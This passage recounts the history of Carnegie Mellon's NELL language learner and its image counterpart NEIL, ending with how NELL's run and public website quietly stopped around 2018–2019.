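NELL had a counterpart for pictures called NEIL, the Never Ending Image Learner, which classified the images that a search engine returned for a noun phrase. This gave NELL an additional view for categories whose members are visible, but not for categories such as music genres. In slides from October 2014, Mitchell listed adding computer vision through NEIL among the project's new directions, although the same slides already showed NEIL in a diagram of NELL's components.

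Mitchell and colleagues write that NEIL also had separate training procedures, while NELL's other learning tasks used NELL's own beliefs as training examples. NEIL's mistakes should therefore have been less closely tied to errors already in the knowledge base. For example, an image search for "cloud layer" would mostly return pictures of the sky, which look nothing like pictures of a quarterback. Mitchell and colleagues don't report whether NEIL ever judged sports positions, or how much it improved NELL's accuracy overall.

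By 2017, few other projects had tried to learn continuously in this way. Carnegie Mellon University named only NELL and NEIL when it urged the Air Force to fund more such research. It also announced a grant to explore combining the two with other sources of common-sense knowledge.

### The end of the run

NELL started on 12 January 2010, according to slides by Mitchell. Its end date is much less clear. The last published count is from 10 July 2017, and the Air Force report described NELL as still operating that October.

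Bryan Kisiel, who had answered most of the technical questions in Carnegie Mellon University's online user group for NELL, last replied there in August 2018. On 20 February 2019, a user asked whether the project's server was down, and on 6 March another wrote that it had been unavailable for some time. In February 2026 these were still the group's newest threads, and the developers had neither replied to them nor announced there that NELL had stopped.

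The website and the learning program may have stopped at different times, since a web server can fail while other machines keep running. The safest conclusion is that NELL ran for at least seven and a half years and that its public website was offline by early 2019.

The loss of the website matters because the project used it to publish the knowledge base and collect corrections. The group's old discussions were still online in February 2026, and anyone who downloaded the beliefs can study them. Repeating the run would be much harder. Kisiel wrote in August 2018 that nearly all of NELL's source code was in a private repository.
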